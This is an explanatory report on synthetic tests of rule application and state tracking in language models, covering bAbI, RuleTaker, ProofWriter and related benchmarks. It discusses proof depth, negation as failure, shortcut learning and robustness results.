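# Synthetic tests of rule application and state tracking in language models: RuleTaker, the boxes task and their successors

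## Rules, states and synthetic tests

A synthetic reasoning test is a set of short problems generated by a computer program. Each problem describes a small invented world, and a language model has to work out what follows from the description. In one family of tests, the description consists of facts and if-then rules, and the model has to decide whether another statement is true. The best-known example is RuleTaker, which *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced to test whether a neural network could learn to apply rules written in English. In the other family, the description gives the starting locations of objects and then a series of moves, and the model has to work out where the objects end up. The test in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) uses boxes as the locations and is called the boxes task below.

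### Facts, rules and proof depth

A fact, such as "Erin is young," is a statement about one individual. A rule, such as "Young people are kind" or "If someone is kind then they are quiet," applies to anyone who meets its condition. The facts and rules that a model receives in one problem, like these three sentences, are usually called a theory.

Forward chaining is the mechanical way to find out what follows. It starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions they satisfy, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. Here the first round adds "Erin is kind", the second adds "Erin is quiet", and the third adds nothing, so it stops.

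Proof depth is the number of rule applications in the longest chain of the shallowest proof of an answer. "Erin is young" has depth 0, because a reader can look it up. "Erin is kind" has depth 1 and "Erin is quiet" depth 2. When a rule has two conditions, the proof can branch, and the longest branch determines the depth. If we add the fact "Erin is tall" and the rule "If someone is quiet and tall then they are calm", the proof that Erin is calm has depth 3, because the branch through "quiet" is the longer one. When an answer has several proofs, the shallowest one determines the depth. Adding the rule "Young people are quiet" would therefore cut the depth of "Erin is quiet" from 2 to 1. Depth measures the least chaining that a problem requires, but not the work of picking the useful rules from among the irrelevant ones.

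None of these sentences bears on whether Erin is rich, so a careful person would answer "unknown". RuleTaker instead adopts the closed-world assumption, under which any statement that can't be proved from the theory counts as false. "Erin is rich" is therefore false, and "Erin is not rich" is true. This gives every question a definite answer, but "false" is hard to justify because a solver has to establish that no chain of rules leads to the statement.

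### States and operations

A second small world has two boxes. In its initial state, Box 1 contains the key and Box 2 contains the cup. A state is how things stand at a given point, and an operation is a sentence that changes the state. The first operation, "Move the key into Box 2", leaves Box 1 empty and both objects in Box 2. The second, "Move the contents of Box 2 into Box 1", leaves both objects in Box 1 and Box 2 empty. If the two operations are swapped, the cup ends up in Box 1 and the key in Box 2. Entity tracking means working out the current state after a series of operations.

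In Erin's world, a conclusion stays true once it is drawn, and the order of the sentences does not matter. In the world of boxes, "Box 1 contains the key" is true, then false, then true again. The boxes task also relies on an unstated convention, similar in role to the closed-world assumption, that an object stays where it is until an operation moves it.

### bAbI, the common ancestor

Both families descend from bAbI, a suite of 20 small question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research published in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). An example of the simplest task is "Mary travelled to the office. Where is Mary?", with a few irrelevant sentences around it. The second task needs two facts. If John is in the playground and has picked up the football, then the football is in the playground. The third needs three facts, as in "Where was the apple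 before the kitchen?" Other tasks cover counting, negation, the relative sizes of objects and finding a path between rooms.

A simulator much like an old text adventure game produces the stories. Characters move between places and pick up, drop and hand over objects, within constraints that keep the world coherent. For example, a character cannot drop an object they do not have. The program turns each command into an English sentence, with some variation in the verbs, and takes the correct answer from the state of the simulated world. The vocabulary is about 150 words. Weston and colleagues gave each system 1,000 training questions per task and counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary. A standard recurrent network of the time averaged 49%. Their best memory network, a design that stores the sentences and searches them, averaged 93%, but its training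 data also marked which sentences were relevant.

The Mary question depends on the unstated rule that whoever travels to a place is then at that place. A model has to learn this rule from the training examples or already know it from other text. As Clark and colleagues point out, nearly all of bAbI works this way, except for a task that states a general rule (sheep are afraid of wolves) and asks about one sheep. RuleTaker states its rules in every problem and changes them from one problem to the next, so a model that fails was at least given the rule. A model that fails on the Mary question may never have learned what travelling does, or may have learned it and lost track of the story. The boxes task resembles bAbI in this respect, since no sentence in it explains what "move" means.

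The original bAbI stories are easy for current models. *BABILong* (2024) makes them harder by scattering the same sentences through long stretches of irrelevant text, and according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), even frontier models have not saturated its three-fact task. Much of the added difficulty presumably comes from finding the three facts.

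### Why a program writes the problems

The most basic reason to use synthetic tests is that the answers are known. A program that builds a theory can also run forward chaining on it, and a program that moves objects can record where they are, so nobody has to label the examples. These programs also record the proof or the relevant sentences along with the answer.

Synthetic tests also let researchers adjust one aspect of difficulty at a time. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such test, ScaleLogic, to train models as well as test them. ScaleLogic's generator can independently set the proof depth, the number of candidate conclusions and the kinds of logical words allowed. Wang and colleagues found that the training needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of proof depth, with an exponent of 1.05 when the rules were plain if-then statements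 and 2.60 when they also included "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed in the simplest setting and multiplied it by about six in the richest. Researchers could not measure this with ordinary mathematics problems, because they cannot vary the depth of those problems while keeping everything else fixed.

*ReSyn* (2026) also notes that running a simple program can produce virtually unlimited problems. A problem generated today cannot have been in last year's training data, but a fixed test file that has been online for years no longer has that protection. Even if a test problem is new, a model may have trained on thousands of others from the same or a similar generator.

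Invented worlds also make it harder for a model to answer from knowledge of the real one. Kim and Schuster observe that a model may have learned from ordinary text that eggs often end up in a bowl, and could then get a recipe question right without following the recipe. Such knowledge doesn't help a model tell whether the key is in Box 2 in the boxes task. RuleTaker has rules like "Big people are rough", and ScaleLogic uses made-up words for its properties. Weston and colleagues went further and released a copy of bAbI with the English words shuffled into nonsense, because they thought a good learning method should do about as well on it as on the original.

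Fixed sentence templates keep the logic of a synthetic test correct but limit the variety of its language, a trade-off that *QMFOL* (2026) describes for RuleTaker and several of its successors. A more serious problem is that the way a program samples its problems can leave patterns that give the answers away. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked bAbI for such patterns by scrambling either the stories or the questions and training a memory network on the result. With the questions assigned at random, so that only the story carried information, the network still scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, including 86% on the football task. On the task about sizes, a network given only the question scored 91%, against 93% for one given the story as well. Probably the same few objects recur in that task with the same relative sizes, so whether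 a cupboard fits in a box hardly depends on the story.

A method like this is a shortcut, meaning that it gets right answers on the test but fails on other problems governed by the same rules. Weston and colleagues had hoped that success or failure on any one task would give unequivocal feedback about a system's abilities. Success did not give such feedback, at least on the tasks where half the input was enough.

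Later designers try to remove patterns that give away the answer. In ScaleLogic, the generator first builds a complete proof for every candidate conclusion, then breaks the proof of each wrong one by deleting or partly reversing a single randomly chosen fact or rule. A wrong candidate therefore looks very much like the right one until someone follows its proof to the break. The work on SimpleLogic takes up the harder question of whether a designer can ever remove all such patterns.

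### How a language model produces an answer

Essentially all current large language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions. The model uses the final list at the last position to produce one new token, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again for the next. The number of layers is fixed in a given model, and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats it as a constant. The stack therefore has the same number of layers for a proof of depth 20 as for a proof of depth 1. A longer problem gives the layers more positions to process in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. Written reasoning,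 also called chain of thought, adds those steps. Once the model has written "Erin is kind", that sentence is part of the input, and the next pass can start from it. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that, for an idealised transformer, a large enough increase in the number of written steps always makes new problems solvable. The later section on permutations covers what a transformer can do without written steps.

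The effect shows up in practice. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, made a 64-layer model, Qwen-2.5-32B, answer school arithmetic problems within 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room for working. It got 39.9% right, compared with 93.8% when it had room to write out its steps. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly call for recalling facts, the extra room raised the score only from 82.0% to 84.4%. However, models have become able to do more without writing anything down, even with a fixed number of layers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models released between 2019 and 2026. The newest, GPT-5.5, had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes.

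A score also depends on how the model was trained and prompted. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task, often many thousands from the same generator that writes the test. A prompted model gets no such training, only instructions and perhaps a couple of worked examples before the question. A reasoning model is trained in a way that leads it to write out long reasoning before it answers. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised, reports that DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded it largely for final answers that a program could check. At the start of 2025, most models reasoned step by step only when a user asked them to. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of that year, found that most new models reasoned this way by default.

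bAbI scores from a single paper show how much this matters. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) lists specialised networks that came close to 100% after training on 10,000 examples. GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, scored 80.34%, and 86.18% when it wrote out its reasoning. When GPT-3 only translated the sentences into logical facts and a logic program did the deducing, the score was 99.99%. It would be a mistake to rank the specialised networks above GPT-3 as reasoners on this evidence. They had 10,000 chances to learn the generator's habits, and GPT-3 had a handful.

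### Right answers, robustness and computation

Three questions recur throughout this report: whether the model's answer is right, whether the model still succeeds when the problems are sampled or worded differently, and what computation produced the answer. Reports of high scores often conflate these questions.

High accuracy on a test does not show that a model is robust. Measuring robustness takes a second test under distribution shift, meaning problems sampled differently from those in training. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the bAbI generator so that it could mix skills the original tasks kept separate. Models learned to follow an object from some stories and to work out who "he" is from others, and were then tested on stories that required both. Models with over 99% accuracy on the original tasks did far worse on the mixtures. Accuracy fell by 30 to 50%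 for general pretrained models and by 50 to 80% for networks designed specially for bAbI. Training on more varied stories helped more than training on a larger number of the old ones, but accuracy on the complex mixtures stayed below 70%. All of these models are small by current standards, so the figures are a poor guide to what a new model would score, but they show that accuracy on the original tasks did not predict the drop or distinguish the two kinds of model.

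It is harder to tell what a model computes, because different procedures can give the same answers. To work out what is in Box 2, a model might update a record of every box after each sentence, or it might wait for the question and then search back for the last sentence that mentioned each object. On many stories, the answers alone wouldn't show which procedure it used. Clark and colleagues claimed only that their model reproduced the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner, and left open whether it was "reasoning" at all. A model's written reasoning offers some evidence, but it can include steps that the answer didn't depend on. Other researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a piece of information, such as the contents of Box 2, from the model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses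 it, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the answer changes.

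## RuleTaker: answering questions from stated facts and rules

In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy described the Advice Taker, a program that would take general knowledge from a person and draw conclusions from it. Later programs of this kind worked, but people had to write the knowledge in a formal logical language, and getting a computer to translate English into such a language has remained hard. Clark and colleagues instead trained a transformer directly on many thousands of questions about facts and rules in English, then tested whether it answered new questions as a logic program would. Earlier experiments had shown that networks could apply a single stated rule, such as "If Joe has visited Potsdam then Anne has visited Tampa", with over 97% accuracy. As far as Clark and colleagues knew, theirs was the first systematic study of transformers working from whole sets of stated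 rules.

### How the generator builds a theory

To build a theory, the generator draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random in a logical notation, and translates them into English at the end. Half of the questions concern theories about people with attributes, such as "Alan is rough". The other half concern animals, which have both attributes and relations to each other, as in "The cat chases the dog". Each theory uses only some of the available names and attributes, so that the conclusion of one rule more often matches the condition of another and there are more chains to follow.

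A rule has one or two conditions and one conclusion. In about four rules out of five, the first condition is about "someone" or "something", so the rule can apply to anyone or anything. In the rest, the first condition names an individual. Any second condition and the conclusion must use a subject that already occurs in the rule. These restrictions keep the English readable, but they exclude much of what people use rules for. For example, the generator can't produce the rule that a father's father is a grandfather, because that rule needs variables for three people and the generator allows only one.

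Next, the program runs forward chaining and records every proof it finds. If no conclusion has a proof as deep as the dataset requires, the program discards the theory and starts again. Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum proof depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

One example in the RuleTaker paper has ten facts about four people, and four rules. Two of the facts are "Bob is big" and "Bob is round". Under the rules, big people are rough, people who are both young and round are kind, people who are both round and big are blue, and rough people are green. In the first round of forward chaining, Bob becomes rough because he is big, and blue because he is round and big. In the second round, he becomes green because he is rough. "Bob is green" therefore has depth 2. No shorter proof exists, because the only rule that leads to "green" requires Bob to be rough,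 which is not a stated fact. "Bob is blue" has depth 1 even though its rule has two conditions, because both conditions are stated facts. "Bob is kind" has no proof, because Bob would have to be young and this doesn't follow from the facts and rules.

Finally, the program translates the theory and the questions into English using a few fixed templates. It can write the same rule as "If someone is big then they are rough", "All big people are rough" or "Big people are rough".

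### Negation as failure

Half of the questions come from theories that can contain the word "not". Suppose a theory consists of the fact "Erin is young" and the rule "If someone is not rich then they are careful". Plain forward chaining can't apply the rule to Erin, because no fact states that she is not rich. RuleTaker uses negation as failure, a convention from logic programming under which a "not" condition holds if the solver has tried to prove the positive statement and failed. The solver can't prove that Erin is rich, so it concludes that she is careful. The closed-world assumption determines how to answer a question about whether Erin is rich, while negation as failure lets the solver use the same missing proof to apply further rules.

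The solver now sorts the rules into layers and completes each layer before starting the next, because it can't use "not rich" until it has finished looking for proofs of "rich". Logicians call a theory stratified if its rules can be sorted this way. A theory is not stratified if, for example, its rules are that people who are not kind are rough and people who are not rough are kind. Erin could then be kind or rough, and the rules don't determine which. The generator discards theories that are not stratified, along with those that contradict themselves.

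Negation as failure also means that a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. If we add "Erin is rich" to the theory, the proof that she is careful no longer holds. In a theory without negation, an extra fact can only add conclusions.

Ordinary readers do not always reason this way. Clark and colleagues give the example of a theory containing only the sentence "If my car does not have gas then it is not working". Their model concludes that the car is not working because it can't prove that the car has gas. A person would more likely say that they don't know whether it has gas. RuleTaker's "true" and "false" labels assume that anything that can't be proved is false, so a model that answers like a sensible reader will sometimes be marked wrong.

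The checks on negation missed some faulty theories. According to the notes in *ruletaker*, the Allen Institute for AI's later rewrite of the generator, the original data accidentally included a few inconsistent theories that were not stratified. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, traced these to a bug in the program that checked stratification. They also found negated facts, which are redundant under the closed-world assumption, and some rules with a form of negation that the formal language does not permit. They regenerated the theories without these faults. Their model, trained to write proofs as well as answers, got 99.2% of answers right on the original data and 99.6% on the repaired data, so the faults probably had little effect on overall scores.

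### Four kinds of question

If most questions at some depth had the answer "true", a model could score well by always answering "true". To avoid this, the generator produces four kinds of question in equal numbers. The table shows each kind for Bob, along with the answer a reader would give by checking the listed facts without applying any rules.

| Question | Origin | Correct answer | Answer from lookup alone |
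|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is green | a conclusion that has a proof | true | false |
| Bob is not green | the negation of such a conclusion | false | true |
| Bob is kind | a statement that has no proof | false | false |
| Bob is not kind | the negation of such a statement | true | true |

For the questions with proofs, the generator takes one conclusion and one negated conclusion at each depth from 0 to the maximum. It then adds the same number of questions about unproven statements. A theory in the deepest dataset can have up to 24 questions. True and false answers are equally common, so random guessing scores 50%.

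A statement without a proof has no ordinary proof depth, so Clark and colleagues based the depth of such questions on how far an attempted proof gets before it fails. Most attempts fail early, so most questions at depth 3 and beyond are about provable conclusions.

### Accuracy by proof depth

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a transformer with about 355 million parameters that its developers had trained on a large amount of ordinary text. RoBERTa takes the theory and the question together as input and, in one pass, outputs a single number, which they interpreted as "true" if it was above zero. The model therefore could not write down an intermediate conclusion such as "Bob is rough" before answering whether Bob is green.

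Each model was trained on one of the five datasets and scored at least 99.2% on new theories from that dataset. All five models were then tested on the 20,192 test questions from the deepest dataset.

| Depth of question | Trained to depth 0 | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
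| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| All | 53.5 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |

(Figures are percentages of correct answers.)

In the first column, the model trained only on lookup questions got about 11% right at depth 5, far below chance. Every true positive statement it saw in training was a listed fact, so it learned to treat any unlisted fact as false, which is the policy in the last column of the earlier table. This policy is right about statements that have no proof, but when "Bob is green" can be proved, it gets both "Bob is green" and "Bob is not green" wrong. Most of the deep questions concern provable conclusions, so the policy fails on most of them. If the model had been wrong only about the positive form, it would have scored near 50%.

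The same explanation probably applies to the model trained to depth 2, which scored 71.1% at depth 3 but only 37.2% at depth 5. It seems to have learned some chaining and to have treated conclusions it could not reach as unproven.

Training to depth 3 instead of depth 2 raised accuracy at depth 5 from 37.2% to 97.6%. Clark and colleagues took this as evidence that the model generalizes to longer chains than it has seen, and within this dataset it did. A model that had only memorized how depth-3 questions look should have failed at depth 5. But depth 5 is only two levels beyond the training data, the theories came from the same generator, and the results from training to depth 2 show that success at the trained depths does not guarantee success at greater ones. The size of the gain also seems to depend on the model. On the full set, training to depth 3 instead of depth 2 raised RoBERTa's accuracy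 from 83.9% to 98.9%, but raised that of BERT, an older relative, only from 90.6% to 95.3%.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) calls the five-step proofs of this early research shallow and tests chains longer than ten steps (covered in a later section).

### Removing one sentence

A model can answer correctly without using the sentences that make the answer correct. To test whether the model used them, Clark and colleagues deleted sentences from the theories one at a time. In the example above, deleting "Big people are rough" removes the proof that Bob is green, so the answer should change from true to false, but deleting a sentence about Alan should leave the answer true.

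Clark and colleagues used the half of the deepest test set that has no negation, because with negation as failure, deleting a sentence can also make a false statement true. That half contained 5,904 questions about provable statements. The theories had about 19 sentences on average, and deleting each one in turn gave 113,978 altered problems. Many statements have more than one proof (Tafjord and colleagues found over 3,000 for some questions), so Clark and colleagues counted a sentence as critical only if every proof used it. 20,746 deletions removed a critical sentence and 93,232 removed an irrelevant one.

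After an irrelevant deletion, the model's answer stayed "true" over 99% of the time. A theorem prover would change its answer to "false" after every critical deletion. Among the 20,549 critical deletions where the model had answered the original question correctly, it changed its answer to "false" in 16,654 (81%) and still answered "true" in the other 3,895.

Accuracy over all the altered problems was 96.3%, compared with 99.4% on the originals. Irrelevant deletions outnumber critical ones by more than four to one, and a model that ignored every deletion would get all of the irrelevant ones right, so this average is not very informative. The 81% accuracy on critical deletions is more useful. It means that in nearly a fifth of the cases where a needed sentence was gone, the model still gave the answer that the sentence had supported.

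Clark and colleagues also used the test to produce a rough explanation of each answer. They deleted each sentence in turn, noted which deletions changed the model's answer, and compared those sentences with the critical ones. The two lists matched exactly for over 70% of the questions. On average, 98.7% of the sentences whose deletion changed the answer were critical, but deleting a critical sentence changed the answer only 86.9% of the time, so the model's errors were mostly missed critical sentences.

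In one example, the model's answer depended on exactly the sentences in the proof. The question was whether the lion visits the rabbit. The lion is red and the lion is cold. Red things are young, and anything cold and young visits the rabbit, so the answer is true. Deleting any of these four sentences changed the model's answer. In another example, the model answered correctly, but its answer depended on only two of the five sentences needed to prove that the squirrel is green. It also depended on a rule unrelated to the proof.

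The model sometimes keeps an answer that has lost its support, possibly because the altered theories are unusual. A program that draws facts and rules at random would probably seldom produce a theory in which a long proof breaks at a single missing link. ScaleLogic, described in the previous section, builds such near misses into every problem.

Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to 99.3% accuracy on RuleTaker, then trained a second model, the attacker, to alter problems so that the first would get them wrong. The attacker could negate the question, delete up to three sentences, and replace up to three facts with rules that yield the same facts. For example, in a theory that states that Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry, it might replace "Dave is smart" with a rule that Dave is smart if Fiona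 is blue and Charlie is furry. A logic program recomputed the correct answer after each change to keep the labels accurate.

The attacker caused the model to answer incorrectly on 28.6% of the problems with one attempt each. Random changes of the same kinds caused errors on 10.4%. Because the attacker deliberately searched for weaknesses, the higher figure overstates how often the model would fail on ordinary variations, but even the random changes produced many more errors than the original test. The attacks' success rate rose with proof length, from 19.3% for proofs of length one to 47.4% for those of length three or more.

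Many of the successful attacks on deep proofs deleted a fact at the very start of the chain, and the model kept answering as if the fact were still there. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the model works backward from the question and stops before it reaches the facts. This would also explain the sentence-removal results, though they inferred it from the model's answers and did not examine its internal activations. The model also often accepted "Dave is big" when the theory contained a rule beginning "If Fiona is round and Dave is big", even though the rule only mentions it as a condition. This looks more like a shortcut, but Gaskell and colleagues think that shortcuts play a minor role, since otherwise the model would have been more brittle. After further training that included the successful attacks, its accuracy on attacked problems rose from 71.4% to 96.9%, so these failures were not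 a fixed limit of the model.

### Theories about birds and circuits

All the tests so far use theories from one generator. Clark and colleagues also tested their models, without further training, on theories that a person had written about two subjects.

The first is a puzzle from McCarthy's work on common sense. Birds can fly unless they are abnormal. Ostriches are abnormal birds, and wounded birds are also abnormal. Arthur is a bird, and nothing shows that he is abnormal, so under negation as failure he can fly. Bill is an ostrich, so he cannot fly. The puzzle has six rules, and Clark and colleagues wrote 40 questions about it in each of two wordings. Every model trained to depth 1 or more answered all of them correctly, except for one mistake by the model trained to depth 5.

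For the second subject, Clark and colleagues wrote four sets of rules about electrical circuits, Electricity1 to Electricity4, with 5, 6, 11 and 12 rules. In Electricity2, a circuit is complete if it has a switch that is on, a complete circuit has a current running through it, and a current makes a light bulb in the circuit glow. None of these words had appeared in the training theories. The model trained to depth 5 scored 96.9%, 98.3% and 91.8% on the first three sets, but 76.7% on Electricity4.

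Models trained on deeper questions did worse on Electricity4. The model trained to depth 1 scored 97.5%, and those trained to depths 2, 3 and 5 scored 93.6%, 86.0% and 76.7%. Clark and colleagues found that in nearly all their failures, the models trained on deeper questions accepted the conclusion of a rule whose conditions did not hold, when they should have judged it false. These failures were concentrated in rules whose conclusion has a different subject from any of the conditions, as in "If a current runs through a bell then the bell is ringing". Clark and colleagues suggested that the models failed on such questions because they were very rare in the training data.

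This may not be the whole explanation. Electricity1 contains rules of the same form, and the model trained to depth 5 did well there. Electricity4 is also the only one of the four sets with a three-condition rule: a current runs only if the circuit is powered, the circuit is complete and a wire is conducting. The generator never produced a rule with more than two conditions. The problems are solvable, since Tafjord and colleagues later scored 97.1% on Electricity4 with a model that inferred one step at a time.

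The lookup-only model, which never applies a rule, scored 91.9% on Electricity4 and 80% on the birds, presumably because most of the questions concern statements that have no proof. The 50% baseline therefore does not apply, and a score above 90% on Electricity4 is weak evidence of chaining. The birds result is better evidence, because the lookup-only model missed 8 questions and the others missed almost none, but it rests on only 40 questions about one theory.

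### Rules in other people's words

RuleTaker's template sentences are much more regular than ordinary English. To test how much the models depended on this regularity, Clark and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite facts and rules in their own words. One worker turned "Bob is cold" into "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". Another description begins with Charlie's green teeth and rough skin, from which the model should infer that Charlie is green and rough. A program checked that each rewritten sentence still mentioned the right attributes, then assembled the sentences into ParaRules, a dataset of about 2,000 theories with 40,000 questions. ParaRules contains only theories about people, without negation.

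The models trained only on template sentences did poorly. The best of them, trained to depth 5, scored 66.6% overall, with 85.8% at depth 0 but only 26.6% at depth 3 and 25.4% at depth 4. The scores at depths 3 and 4 are again below chance, probably because a model that fails to recognize one rewritten sentence in a chain treats the conclusion as unproven.

Clark and colleagues then trained a model on both the template theories to depth 3 and part of ParaRules. It scored 98.8% on the ParaRules test questions, and 90.1% at depth 4. None of the rewritten test sentences had appeared in the training data, so the model could not have matched them word for word. But they came from the same kind of task and expressed the same small set of attributes, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests paraphrase and not arbitrary English. The gap between the first models' 66.6% and this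 model's 98.8% suggests that the first models had trouble mainly with reading the rewritten sentences, since a model that had learned to read them could chain them nearly as well as the originals.

The right answer is also open to question. A strict reasoner would not conclude that a person with green teeth is green. The labels in ParaRules come from the logical theory that the crowdworkers started with, so a model is marked correct when it takes the loose reading. Clark and colleagues want a model to be both rigorous and tolerant of loose phrasing, and they note that these aims conflict.

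### The part played by earlier training

RoBERTa was pretrained on a large amount of English text before it was trained on these theories. To test how much this mattered, Clark and colleagues consistently replaced every word in the depth-3 dataset with a random one, which kept the logical structure but left sentences that neither made sense nor followed English grammar. After training on the scrambled version, RoBERTa scored 83.3% on its test questions, compared with 99.3% on the original. This falls short of the standard that Weston and colleagues set with their scrambled copy of bAbI.

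ESIM, a network with no such earlier training on large amounts of text, scored 84.2% on the unscrambled depth-3 questions. This is close to RoBERTa's result on the scrambled ones, although the two networks differ in other ways. Both scores are far above 50%, so a model can learn much of the task from RuleTaker's own examples. A simpler network, which Clark and colleagues ran to check that the task was not trivial, reached only 57.8%.

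Broad knowledge of English doesn't make up for a lack of training on the task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IFDNS*, gave RuleTaker questions to GPT-4o, a 2024 model far larger than RoBERTa, without fine-tuning it. It scored 61.8% when it answered directly and 75.2% when it wrote out its reasoning first. GPT-4o is well behind the current frontier, so these figures are a poor guide to what today's models would score. As with the bAbI scores, the comparison with a fine-tuned model is uneven, because RoBERTa had seen tens of thousands of examples of how RuleTaker treats missing information. Part of GPT-4o's shortfall may come from unfamiliarity with such conventions rather than trouble with chaining.

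Researchers still use RuleTaker to test new designs. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) describes a network that passes its input repeatedly through the same block of layers. The paper reports a score of 97.6% on RuleTaker after training on 5,000 examples, with an average of 5.2 passes. The score shows that the design can learn the task, but not that the repeated passes were necessary, since RoBERTa had already scored above 99% in 2020 with a fixed number of layers.

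### Reasoning or imitation of a reasoner

Clark and colleagues called their models limited "soft theorem provers" and claimed only that the models emulate a formal reasoner's inputs and outputs. The accuracy figures support this claim for theories like those in the training data. In the sentence-removal test, however, the model's answer stayed the same in 19% of cases, where a formal reasoner's would have changed.

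Clark and colleagues hoped that models that answer from stated rules would let people correct a system by editing its rules, or ask it about imaginary worlds. In a demonstration on the project's page, they give the model a theory in which metals conduct electricity, insulators do not, iron things are metal and nails are made of iron. It answers that nails conduct electricity. When they change one rule so that iron things are insulators, the answer becomes false. The model evidently does not just rely on what it knows about real nails. But under the closed-world assumption the answer would be false even without the rule about insulators, because nothing in the new theory makes nails metal. The example therefore can't show that the model followed the new chain from iron to insulators.

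Clark and colleagues also saw a risk that their generator might rarely or never produce some important types of theory. A model trained on its data could then have blind spots that no test from the same generator would reveal. Electricity4 was a minor example. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, soon found a larger one by building a set of RuleTaker-style theories with a method that selects hard logical problems. A RoBERTa model trained on the original data scored 98.7% on the standard test and 59.6% on the new set, where guessing gives 50%.

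## ProofWriter and later tests that ask for the proof

A model that guesses on RuleTaker gets half the questions right. A model can also reach a right answer by a wrong method, such as calling every unlisted statement false without trying any rules. Guessing and wrong methods succeed much less often when the model must also supply the proof. If a theory has 19 sentences and the proof uses five of them, there are 11,628 ways to pick the five, and the model also has to connect them correctly.

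ProofWriter, the system that Tafjord and colleagues trained on RuleTaker theories, writes such proofs. In one example, the question is whether Charlie is quiet. Charlie is blue and big. Blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are both big and young are quiet. ProofWriter's proof shows that Charlie is kind, then young, and therefore quiet. It cites each sentence by its number and states each intermediate conclusion, such as "Charlie is kind".

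A program compares the model's proof with a list of all the valid proofs and gives credit only for an exact match, so a proof with one wrong sentence scores zero. This can separate systems with the same answer accuracy. PRover, an earlier system by Saha and colleagues, selects the sentences and connections that belong in a proof and then assembles them with a separate optimization program. At depth 5, PRover and ProofWriter both answered 99.3% of questions correctly, but 65.1% of PRover's proofs were correct, compared with 86.4% of ProofWriter's.

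### Whole proofs and single steps

Tafjord and colleagues trained two versions of ProofWriter from T5, a transformer with 11 billion parameters. The whole-proof version takes the theory and the question and generates the answer and the complete proof in a single output.

The step-by-step version does forward chaining, with a neural network applying the rules. The model is given the theory but not the question, and it outputs one new conclusion that follows from a single rule, along with the sentences it used. A surrounding program adds each conclusion to the theory and runs the model again until it outputs "None". The program then looks for the question among the conclusions.

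If the program finds "Charlie is quiet" on the list, it answers "true" because the model derived that sentence. The program builds the proof by tracing back through the steps that led to the sentence, so the proof contains only steps the model took. In the whole-proof version, the answer need not depend on the proof the model writes.

Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on theories up to depth 3 and tested them up to depth 5 to see how they handled longer proofs than those in training.

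| Depth | Answers, whole-proof | Answers, step-by-step | Proofs, whole-proof | Proofs, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

(Percentages correct, under the closed-world assumption.)

The whole-proof version wrote slightly better proofs at the depths it had trained on, but its performance dropped sharply on deeper ones. The step-by-step version's performance hardly declined, presumably because the last step of a deep proof is much like the first, with the model applying one rule to a slightly longer list of sentences.

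The whole-proof version's overall proof score was 88.9% despite the sharp drop at depth 5, partly because about 8,000 of the roughly 20,000 test questions concern statements with no proof. The correct output for these is "None", and the model got 99.6% of them right.

A model can get more answers right than another model but fewer proofs. A smaller whole-proof model, with 770 million parameters, got 92.3% of the depth-5 answers right, compared with 72.9% for the large model. But only 12.4% of the smaller model's proofs were right, compared with 27.4% for the large one.

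Tafjord and colleagues also had the whole-proof model check its own proofs. For each step, they gave it only the cited sentences and asked whether the stated conclusion followed. At the depths it had trained on, nearly all of its correct proofs passed. At depth 5, about half of them failed, leaving only 13.8% of questions with a correct proof that passed. The model answers one-step questions almost perfectly, so the failed proofs probably cited the right sentences but stated a wrong intermediate conclusion.

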